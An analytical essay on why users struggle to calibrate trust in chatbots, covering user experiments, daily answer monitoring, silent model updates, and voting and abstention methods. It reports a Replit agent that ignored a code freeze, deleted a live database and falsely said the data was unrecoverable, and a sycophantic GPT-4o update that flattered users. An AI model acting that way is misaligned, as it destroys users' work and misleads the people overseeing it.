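Chatbot users can't learn a separate rule for every kind of question, so they have to generalize. In the pasteurizer experiments, distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions but not to independent components. This makes sense for a pump, whose functions share parts. But a chatbot does everything with the same model, so a user who reasoned this way might distrust its legal summaries after seeing it miscount mugs.

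Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who had seen a model get something right or wrong judged where else it would succeed. They collected 19,000 examples of these judgments, covering 79 tasks from two sets of benchmarks. The judgments were regular enough for software to predict, but the models' performance didn't match them well. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

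Greater capability can make the outcome worse. Suppose a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 20, so that a model is worth using only where it is right more than about 95 percent of the time. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so the user gives it only simple lookups. It gets 98 percent of them right, for an average gain of 0.58 per question. The user is impressed when a strong model completes a difficult proof, and then gives it every kind of question. It gets 93 percent right, for an average loss of 0.47. The strong model might be better than the weak one on every question, but the user has given it questions on which it isn't accurate enough to be worth using.

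GPT-4 is now old, and users' mistaken generalizations will cause harm less often with models that make fewer errors. The hypothetical loss would disappear if the strong model's accuracy rose above 95 percent, but it would return if users then took on higher-stakes work.

Mistakes on easy tasks might make people more cautious, because an adviser who makes them is hard to predict. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 people. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The bids measured reliance, because a higher bid gave a better chance of using the tool and cost real money.

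People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in a questionnaire, people's expectations of AI's performance fell slightly more after errors on easy tasks. So the pattern of errors may have affected what people thought of AI without affecting how much they relied on it.

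The bids also responded weakly to accuracy. A person who wanted only to maximize average winnings would bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success, which would be 45, 35 and 25 cents if the ten demonstrations were a fair guide. The actual bids fell by only 6 cents over this range, instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing this well could explain why the bids were low, but not fully why they changed so little.

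Errors on the five simplest diagrams are surprising, but they form as clear a pattern as errors on the five most complex, so this experiment didn't compare a predictable tool with an unpredictable one. Anthis and colleagues therefore separate two properties that others often combine: whether a tool's abilities match what people expect, and how clearly people can see what those abilities are. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people use it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do.

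### Answers that disagree

People notice when an AI contradicts itself and think less of it. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They answered, then read one, two or three passages from a chatbot, each naming either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's ability lower than those whose passages agreed.

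People also relied less on the AI when the passages conflicted. When all the passages agreed on an answer that differed from the participant's own, 54 of 57 people switched to the AI's answer. When three passages split two to one against the participant, 38 of 54 switched.

People were about as likely to make these switches when their first answer was right as when it was wrong. Among those facing a two-to-one split, 71 percent of people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 69 percent of people who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Disagreement made people follow the AI less often, whether or not the majority was right. Some participants said they had simply gone with the answer that appeared twice.

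When the passages agreed on the wrong country, 18 of the 19 people who had first answered correctly gave up their answer. Nothing warned them of the error, which is the danger of systematic errors. However, the researchers presented the questions as a test of reading comprehension, so some participants may have given the passages' answer without believing it.

Average comprehension scores were similar for people who had read consistent and inconsistent passages. After adjustment for factors such as the number of correct passages, inconsistency was associated with better comprehension among people who read two passages. Several participants said that the conflict had made them stop and think. There was no clear benefit with three passages, perhaps because going with the majority was easier than weighing the arguments.

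An AI can also contradict itself within a single answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and found that they treated contradictions as a sign of unreliability. They then ran an experiment with 308 people, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves.

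That last effect rests on few examples. The contradictions occurred naturally, in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. The design also can't show whether people would reject a right answer because its explanation was muddled.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes a later experiment that deliberately varied how consistent a model's responses were and found the same drop in reliance. Among participants who had watched a video presenting language models as machines, agreement with the model's answers fell from 87 percent when its responses were consistent to 57 percent when they were not. Participants who had not seen that video reacted less strongly, perhaps because people who think of a model as a machine expect it to behave more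 consistently.

Disagreement between a model's responses doesn't always reduce trust. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) reports that displaying several responses had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people thought a system was. In interviews, users said they had compared the responses to check them. Some took differences between responses as a sign of broad knowledge, especially on subjective matters. That interpretation is sensible for advice on a birthday present, where several suggestions can be good, but mistaken for a question with one right answer.

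In all these experiments, the researchers showed participants the inconsistency. But someone who asks a chatbot a question once sees only one answer, and can't tell from it whether the model would repeat that answer every time or half the time.

### Confidence in a single answer

People who see only one answer tend to judge it by how it reads. Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people a language model's answers to 40 test questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants consistently overestimated the model's accuracy (UC Irvine, 2025). Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

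The researchers describe a calibration gap, which is the difference between users' confidence in the model's answers and the model's internal confidence. They also describe a discrimination gap, because users were worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers had the model express its confidence in words, for example by saying it was "somewhat sure". So part of the problem was that useful information inside the model didn't reach users.

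People can also fail to notice that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some also had access to AI advice. The researchers chose details that their model nearly always got wrong, and in one study they showed participants wrong answers that they had generated in advance.

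| Study | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, and the effect was about as strong as when people had to ask for it. Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence. When no money was at stake, AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the rate of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent.

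Participants in Study 2 were more careful when money was at stake, but they still lost money on average. They gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They asked for advice slightly less often than participants with nothing at stake, and their rate of correct answers with AI was 17 percent, compared with 10 percent. Based on the reported rates, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost less than 3. Both groups could have avoided any loss by always declining to answer.

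Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such poor advice can't be sensible delegation. But participants didn't know that the advice was poor, and people who have found chatbots right about most things have some reason to follow them. The questions were also deliberately unusual. Some leading models answered most of them correctly, though all of those the team checked failed on the hardest one. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often AI advice misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when a model fails on a question that its user can't recognize as risky.

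### What feedback changes

The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game learned quickly because they saw the result of every decision. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can judge a chatbot without such feedback. Participants answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation showed how much the adviser's record had affected the participant.

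When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, advisers with a perfect record persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for advisers that had always been wrong. Without feedback, helpful advisers persuaded them 38 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 48 percent. Participants could not reliably tell from the conversations alone which advisers were helpful. Their reliance usually started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

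This design separates accuracy from predictability. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as predictable as one that is always right, and a person who knows its record can answer every question correctly by choosing the other option. An adviser that is right half the time gives no help. In the first experiment, which included feedback, the average shift towards the adviser's position was largest for the accurate adviser, followed by the one that was right half the time. The difference between that adviser and the one that was always wrong wasn't statistically significant, with about 40 people in each group. Participants therefore seem to have responded more to how often an adviser was right than to how informative it was.

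An adviser's good record also left participants open to being misled. In the fifth conversation, some of the previously accurate advisers argued for a false answer and moved participants' confidence towards it by about 46 points, roughly the average shift for all the accurate advisers. The four earlier correct answers had given participants a reason to trust the adviser, but no way to tell that the next answer would be false.

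People do better in some settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with an AI. They missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them on 1.7 percent of the occasions when it could have. Their judgment of when to rely on it also improved. These rates are much lower than those in Marcoccia and colleagues' studies, but the results don't conflict, because those studies deliberately used questions the AI got wrong.

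### An experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied a language model's accuracy and consistency independently. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, observes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. Bansal and colleagues came closest, but they used a simple adviser that answered only "defective" or "not defective". Anthis and colleagues varied the number and location of errors but kept the pattern easy to see, and they recommend varying how easily people can learn it.

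A direct test could use four versions of a model, two that are right 90 percent of the time and two that are right 70 percent of the time. In each pair, one version would always fail on the same recognizable kind of question and the other would fail at random. Researchers could measure participants' trust, how often they accepted answers, and how much they earned. People who attended only to average accuracy would rely equally on both versions in a pair, so they would earn no more with the version whose failures they could have avoided.

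## Observations of chatbots in use and surveys of users

Outside a laboratory, researchers can't control how accurate or consistent a chatbot is, but they can ask it the same question every day and record the answers. A team of British fact checkers did this for ten weeks in 2026. Their first results, in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, are mixed.

### The same questions every day

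Full Fact, a charity, put a fixed set of questions to several leading chatbots daily. For the first report, its staff hand-annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time (repeatability) and when asked in different ways (stability).

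Full Fact found that the chatbots were accurate and reliable on many of the questions and clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. A chatbot could be wrong one day and right the next, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Other weaknesses were easier to describe. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a single answer to questions on which the UK's four nations have different rules. A user who knows this can name the nation in the question or check the date of a figure, but these precautions would not have helped someone who happened to ask on a Sunday when the chatbot answered incorrectly.

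If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 95 percent of days, a single test has a 5 percent chance of catching an error, but ten weeks of daily tests have a 97 percent chance of catching at least one. Over two weeks in February 2026, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's news, in six regions and languages, but collected only one answer per chatbot to each question. Many of the chatbots got more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. They did worse in Hindi, and much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. These results show users where to be careful, but not whether a chatbot would give the same answer again.

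When a question is repeated later, more than one thing may have changed in the meantime, as an earlier trial by Full Fact shows. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims circulating online just before publishing fact checks of them, then asked again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in five months. ChatGPT, Grok and two of the Gemini models said that an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission, was real. Grok later used Full Fact's article to correct its answer, while the two Gemini models repeated the mistake. When the reporters asked whether Britain had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, Grok correctly answered no but attributed a remark to him that he had not made. The second time, it dropped the remark but wrongly said that he wasn't the mayor.

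Grok's answer about the image changed because better evidence had become available, and users should want a chatbot to change its answers for that reason. New evidence doesn't explain the mistake about the mayor. Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked, so the trial gives no error rate.

Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI made a similar objection and added that the prompts had contained links to posts instead of the images themselves. These are fair criticisms of the error count. But Full Fact tested three Gemini models because it couldn't tell which version people get when they open the app, and ordinary users can't tell either.

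### Changes under an unchanged name

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It was noticeably more sycophantic, which meant that it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had expected a subtle change and hadn't announced it. It began restoring the previous version on April 28. By then OpenAI had released five major updates in a year under the name GPT-4o.

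Tests of competence had not revealed the problem. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics and coding, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version. Its early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together caused the problem. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which can favor agreeable answers. Someone who had learned to treat the old version's praise as a sign of good work could no longer do so, even if the new version was just as good at mathematics.

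A service can also get worse when nobody has retrained the model. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident record, describes a bug that degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from August 5 to September 4, 2025. A separate bug affected some responses from Sonnet 4 and two other models from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 were affected in the worst hour. Two people using the model during that hour could therefore have formed quite different opinions of it. Anthropic said that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand, which is relevant to the company's integrity but didn't help users who relied on bad responses.

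Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, similarly complained for weeks in 2026 that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster responses, but slightly less capable work |
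| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Hidden instruction to keep responses short | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code, with a 3 percent drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic did explain the new default in a message inside the program, and users could change it back, although most didn't. The company couldn't have warned anyone about the bug, which human reviewers and several kinds of automated test had missed.

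Anthropic's engineers at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Random errors cause this problem for anyone who monitors a model. If a system always gave the same result, a single failure on a task it used to solve would prove that something had changed. But if a system makes random errors and its success rate falls from 90 to 87 percent, a user would need results from about 1,800 tasks before the change and another 1,800 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test. At 20 tasks a day, collecting each set of results would take three months, and the instruction to keep responses short lasted four days. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one user audited 6,852 session files, but few customers have that much data.

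### What a track record is worth after an update

Someone who has given a system 300 typical tasks without seeing an error can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. A system that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting through all 300. But once the provider replaces the model, the user has no results for the new version.

Under the tax adviser's payoffs, a more accurate update can leave a careful user much worse off. Suppose model A always fails on the same ten of every hundred tasks, and a user who knows which ones gives it only the other 90 and gets no errors. The provider then replaces A with a version that fails on only seven tasks, all of which A got right. If the user keeps giving it the same 90 tasks, it gets seven of them wrong. The average yield per task falls from 0.9 to −0.57, although overall accuracy has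 risen from 90 to 93 percent.

This is a worst case, and an old record usually keeps some value. Successive models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so they probably share weaknesses too. The changes to Claude Code didn't touch the models' weights, so much of what users had learned about those models presumably still held. How much of the record to discard depends on what changed, and users often can't find that out unless the provider tells them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

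### An agent that broke an explicit instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

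The agent had already built much of a working app from instructions in ordinary English, so a general inability to follow instructions doesn't explain what happened. A single case like this can show that a clear instruction doesn't always stop a capable agent. An instruction in a prompt is more text for the model to process, so it can make an action much less likely but doesn't block it as removing the agent's access to the database would.

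The case doesn't show how often agents delete databases. Journalists report the deletions and ignore the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the rate could be one in a thousand sessions or one in a million. It also doesn't show whether the error was systematic or random. To find out, Replit would have had to restore the app to its earlier state and run the agent from there many times. If the agent deleted the database every time, engineers could look for the cause in the prompt or the state of the app. If it did so in one run out of 50, Lemkin couldn't have known in advance whether his run would be the bad one, even if he had understood the prompt perfectly. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked, but a model generates such explanations in the same way as its other text, and they are poor evidence of what caused its behavior.

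Broken instructions don't seem to be confined to one product or one year. Lemkin said that the agent violated the freeze again soon afterwards. The AI Downside's *‘It Invented the Feathers’* (2026) collects complaints from the forum Hacker News, including some from programmers whose models ignored rules written in their project files. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the commentator Mowshowitz, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what a user wants. These complaints and impressions are no better than the Replit case as evidence of how often models break instructions, but they suggest that greater competence hasn't made the problem go away.

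### What users say about reliability

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude about what they wanted from AI and what they feared might go wrong. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The most common concern was unreliability, which 26.7 percent of participants named, according to AI Native Landscape's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*. Participants named 2.3 concerns each on average, so many of those who mentioned unreliability may have worried more about something else. Eighty-one percent of participants said AI was advancing the life they wanted.

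The word "unreliability" covers several problems. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* describes the same complaints as being about hallucinations, or made-up statements, and quotes a user who lost many hours of work to them. People can lose hours to a model that is often wrong, but also to one that is rarely wrong, if it gives no sign of when and may have handled the same request well the day before. The 26.7 percent therefore doesn't separate complaints about low accuracy from complaints about inconsistency. The participants were also volunteers with Claude accounts, so people who had given up on chatbots because of their mistakes were probably underrepresented.

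Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks about use, ability and trust separately. Its 2025 survey ran from May 29 to June 23 and drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries (ADTmag, 2026). The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) with Stack Overflow's own results on complex tasks.

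| Developers who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust the accuracy of the output | 31% | 46% |
| Say the tools handle complex tasks badly (professionals only) | 35% | 29% |

At least 30 percent of developers in 2025 distrusted the output of AI tools but used them or planned to, assuming the same people answered the questions about use and trust. Trust also fell while professionals' opinion of the tools' ability improved slightly, perhaps because developers were judging ability separately from whether they could count on any given result. The Decoder reports that they complained that AI-generated code is often "almost right, but not quite", and such code is hard to tell from correct code without checking it.

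The figures fit other explanations too. As adoption spread, more respondents may have been reluctant users whose employers expected them to use AI. The trust question also covered only accuracy, so the answers can't show that inconsistency bothered people. Our World in Data cautions that the respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. In 2026, Stack Overflow also reworded its question about use, which makes later figures hard to compare with these.

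The general public may be more trusting than programmers. An October 2025 report on AI assistants by the broadcasting organizations EBU and BBC cites a finding that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The most popular tools aren't necessarily the most accurate. When the British consumer group Which? tested several AI tools for *Can you trust AI*, ChatGPT got the second-lowest score, although almost half of the AI users in the group's survey used it. AI companies have since replaced many of the models from that period.

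Some polls about trust in AI measure trust in the companies that develop it. Anthropic found that only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Someone who distrusts the companies can still believe what a chatbot tells them about tax. But the companies decide when to replace a model and whether to announce it, so that person has a reason to keep retesting a chatbot that has done well so far.

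## Reliance based on repeated answers, stated confidence and forecasts of success

Users of an erratic model usually can't make it steadier, but they can choose which of its answers to act on. They can ask several times and take the most common answer, act only when confidence in an answer is high, or predict whether the model will succeed before asking it. These methods restore different kinds of predictability and fail under different conditions.

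### Taking the most common answer

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed majority voting for language models in 2022 and called it self-consistency. A program samples several chains of reasoning for the same question and returns the most common final answer. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points without further training.

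Model B is right 90 percent of the time on every task. Taking the majority answer from five tries raises that to 99.1 percent, because the majority is wrong only if at least three tries are wrong. The share of tasks that B gets right five times in a row rises from 59 to 96 percent when each answer is a majority of five tries. Model A stays at 90 percent, because its tries at any one task are either all right or all wrong. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 40 percent of the time, taking the majority lowers accuracy to about 32 percent with five tries and about 15 percent with 25.

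Voting therefore makes a model's answers more repeatable, but the repeated answer can be wrong. On yes-or-no questions, voting removes random errors where the model is usually right, but makes it consistently wrong where it is usually wrong. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. For example, if a model is right 40 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

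Choosing a model's most frequent answer by vote often makes a right answer less likely on questions that are hard for the model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, using 64 answers to each question from two small models. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. The averages rose because the questions that improved gained more in total than the others lost. On the question where voting hurt Qwen most, the chance fell by 47 points, so the model must have been right on nearly half of its tries, with one wrong answer slightly more common.

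Both models were close to guessing, so they could be expected to prefer a wrong answer often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested stronger models, including two Qwen3 models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off without changing the weights. On average, these two models got fewer than half of their tries right on 37 percent of questions with reasoning off, and on 14 percent with it on. But with reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. For the smaller model, the chance of a match on one set of mathematics problems rose from 38 to 51 percent.

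The two effects roughly canceled out. On the same problems, a vote over eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned. It would have removed nearly all of model B's errors, so asking again doesn't fix most of these models' errors. Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident answers in 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, and none did significantly better than a simple majority.

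A user could instead ask several different models the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Some of the majority's shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as the best one.

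Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found much less overlap between models' repeated errors when the models wrote out their answers instead of choosing from a list. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error as consistently on only 9.6 percent. A list of options may lead different models to the same mistake, so a second model is probably more useful as a safeguard on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

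### Voting at each step of a long task

Voting is especially valuable in long tasks, where even a low error rate per step makes most attempts fail. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The team gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, which received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The program kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

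If the model makes the right move with probability p, and its wrong votes all go to the same alternative, the right move gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

For the 100-step job described earlier, in which each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of success from about 37 percent to 99.99 percent and takes only about three samples per step. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it rises slowly even for very long jobs.

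Meyerson and colleagues' system made its million moves without an error. It discarded very long or badly formatted responses, which tended to contain the errors that recur on the same step. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. Because the prompt included the strategy, the experiment tested whether a model can follow instructions reliably, not whether it can work out what to do.

A single difficult step can make voting fail. Suppose that at one step a model makes the right move 40 percent of the time and the same wrong move the other 60 percent, and that it never errs elsewhere. The job succeeds 40 percent of the time without voting, about 23 percent of the time if the winning move must lead by three votes, and less than 2 percent of the time if it must lead by ten. *LEAD* (2026) reports this kind of failure in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle, where the same voting rule failed at a few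 hard steps because the model repeatedly chose the same wrong move.

Designers therefore need to know the error rate on the worst step as well as the average. Meyerson and colleagues looked for recurring errors beforehand by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and the model got no step wrong both times. This was reassuring but not conclusive, because if 100 of the million steps had been hard, the sample would have had a 38 percent chance of missing all of them.

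### Acting only on confident answers

A vote produces an answer to every question, even when the repeated answers disagree widely. Selective prediction gives an answer only if a confidence score is high enough, and the remaining questions can go to a person or another system. The score might be a percentage the model states, the probability it assigns to its answer, or how much several answers agree.

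*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to set the threshold. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers, chooses a target error rate such as 5 percent, and finds the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers meet that target. With a stricter target, the system generally answers fewer questions.

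The tax adviser described earlier, who loses 20 from an error and pays 0.5 for a check, should skip the check only if an answer is at least 97.5 percent likely to be right. The adviser needs good calibration so that answers given 97.5 percent confidence are right about that often, and good discrimination so that many answers reach that level. Discrimination is the weak point, since Rabanser and colleagues found no noticeable improvement in it on GAIA. When discrimination is poor, a threshold will either accept many wrong answers or reject many right ones.

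The best-known alternative to asking for a rating is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. It measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. A program samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

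H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

If ten answers all report four mugs, H is 0, even if their wording differs. If eight report four and two report five, H is 0.50. An even split gives 0.69. The system abstains when H is high.

### Confident errors that recur

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy's discrimination score for telling errors from right answers was 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent.

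This gap is partly a matter of definition, since the team selected the second group of errors for their lack of variation. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) also points out that Farquhar and colleagues had said their method was not aimed at confident errors. Tan and colleagues' other results are more informative. Varying errors were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were not. If this trend continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of errors. Other warning signs also worked less well on self-consistent errors. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B judged whether its own answers to science questions were true, discrimination was 0.76 for varying errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones.

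How reliably agreement indicates a correct answer depends on the difficulty of the questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong. Althoubi cites a study by Ding that used the same kind of graduate-level science questions as Bahuguna. When more than 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. That figure is approximate because students ran the model separately and didn't record its version. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. *HACK* (2025) found that confident errors were even more common in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

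Phillips and colleagues tested abstention rules on four small models answering short factual questions. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, thresholds based only on entropy missed strict targets by a wide margin, because some errors had such low entropy that even the strictest threshold let them through.

The team got better results by adding a second score from a classifier trained on the model's internal state and on examples of right and wrong answers. The combined score came much closer to its targets but brought no reliable benefit on the hardest medical questions. Tan and colleagues also improved detection of self-consistent errors by having a second model process each answer and examining that model's internal state. Both methods require questions with known answers and access to a model's internal state, which a person using a chatbot on a website doesn't have.

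Turning reasoning on can even reverse what a confidence score indicates. In the smaller Qwen3 model, Althoubi found that a high probability for the final answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off and of error with reasoning on. A company that set its threshold in one mode and then switched to the other would accept the wrong answers.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

A threshold that meets its target on past questions may miss it on new ones, if only by chance. Conformal abstention adds a margin to allow for this, which gives a mathematical guarantee about the error rate on new questions. The guarantee does not depend on how the model works, which makes it attractive for systems that nobody fully understands. It holds only if the new question is exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means that all the questions come from the same source and the new one could equally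 well have appeared anywhere among the old.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that two guarantees with similar wording can differ greatly. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 20 of them and gets 5 of those wrong. The chance that it answers a question and is wrong is 5 percent, but the chance that an answer it gives is wrong is 25 percent. Some earlier methods limit only the first figure. Someone reading an answer needs a limit on the second, which both that paper and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aim to provide.

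The price of a guarantee is silence. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte on how much a system must abstain. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target error rate is a lower figure α, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. A system that abstained only on wrong answers would achieve this minimum. For a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time and a target of 1 percent, the minimum is about 9 percent.

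Real systems have to abstain far more often than a perfect filter would, because their scores don't cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tested a filter on 1,440 claims about which objects appear in an image, half of them true and half false. To keep errors to 5 percent of accepted claims, the filter could accept only 18 percent of all the claims. A perfect filter could have accepted about 53 percent under the same limit.

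Even when a guaranteed error rate holds exactly, it is an average across questions. Suppose a tax chatbot answers 1,000 questions, of which 900 are routine and 100 are from people who earned income in two countries. If it gets 1 percent of the routine questions and 41 percent of the two-country questions wrong, it makes 50 errors, which meets a guarantee of 5 percent. But someone with income in two countries has a 41 percent chance of getting a wrong answer.

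The company could set a separate threshold for each group it can recognize in advance, but it would then need enough known answers from every group. For example, it takes 59 cases without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. Rare situations may never supply that many, and an individual case treated as its own group cannot. This is the reference-class problem again, since the guarantee holds for the class the company chose but not necessarily for every narrower class a customer belongs to.

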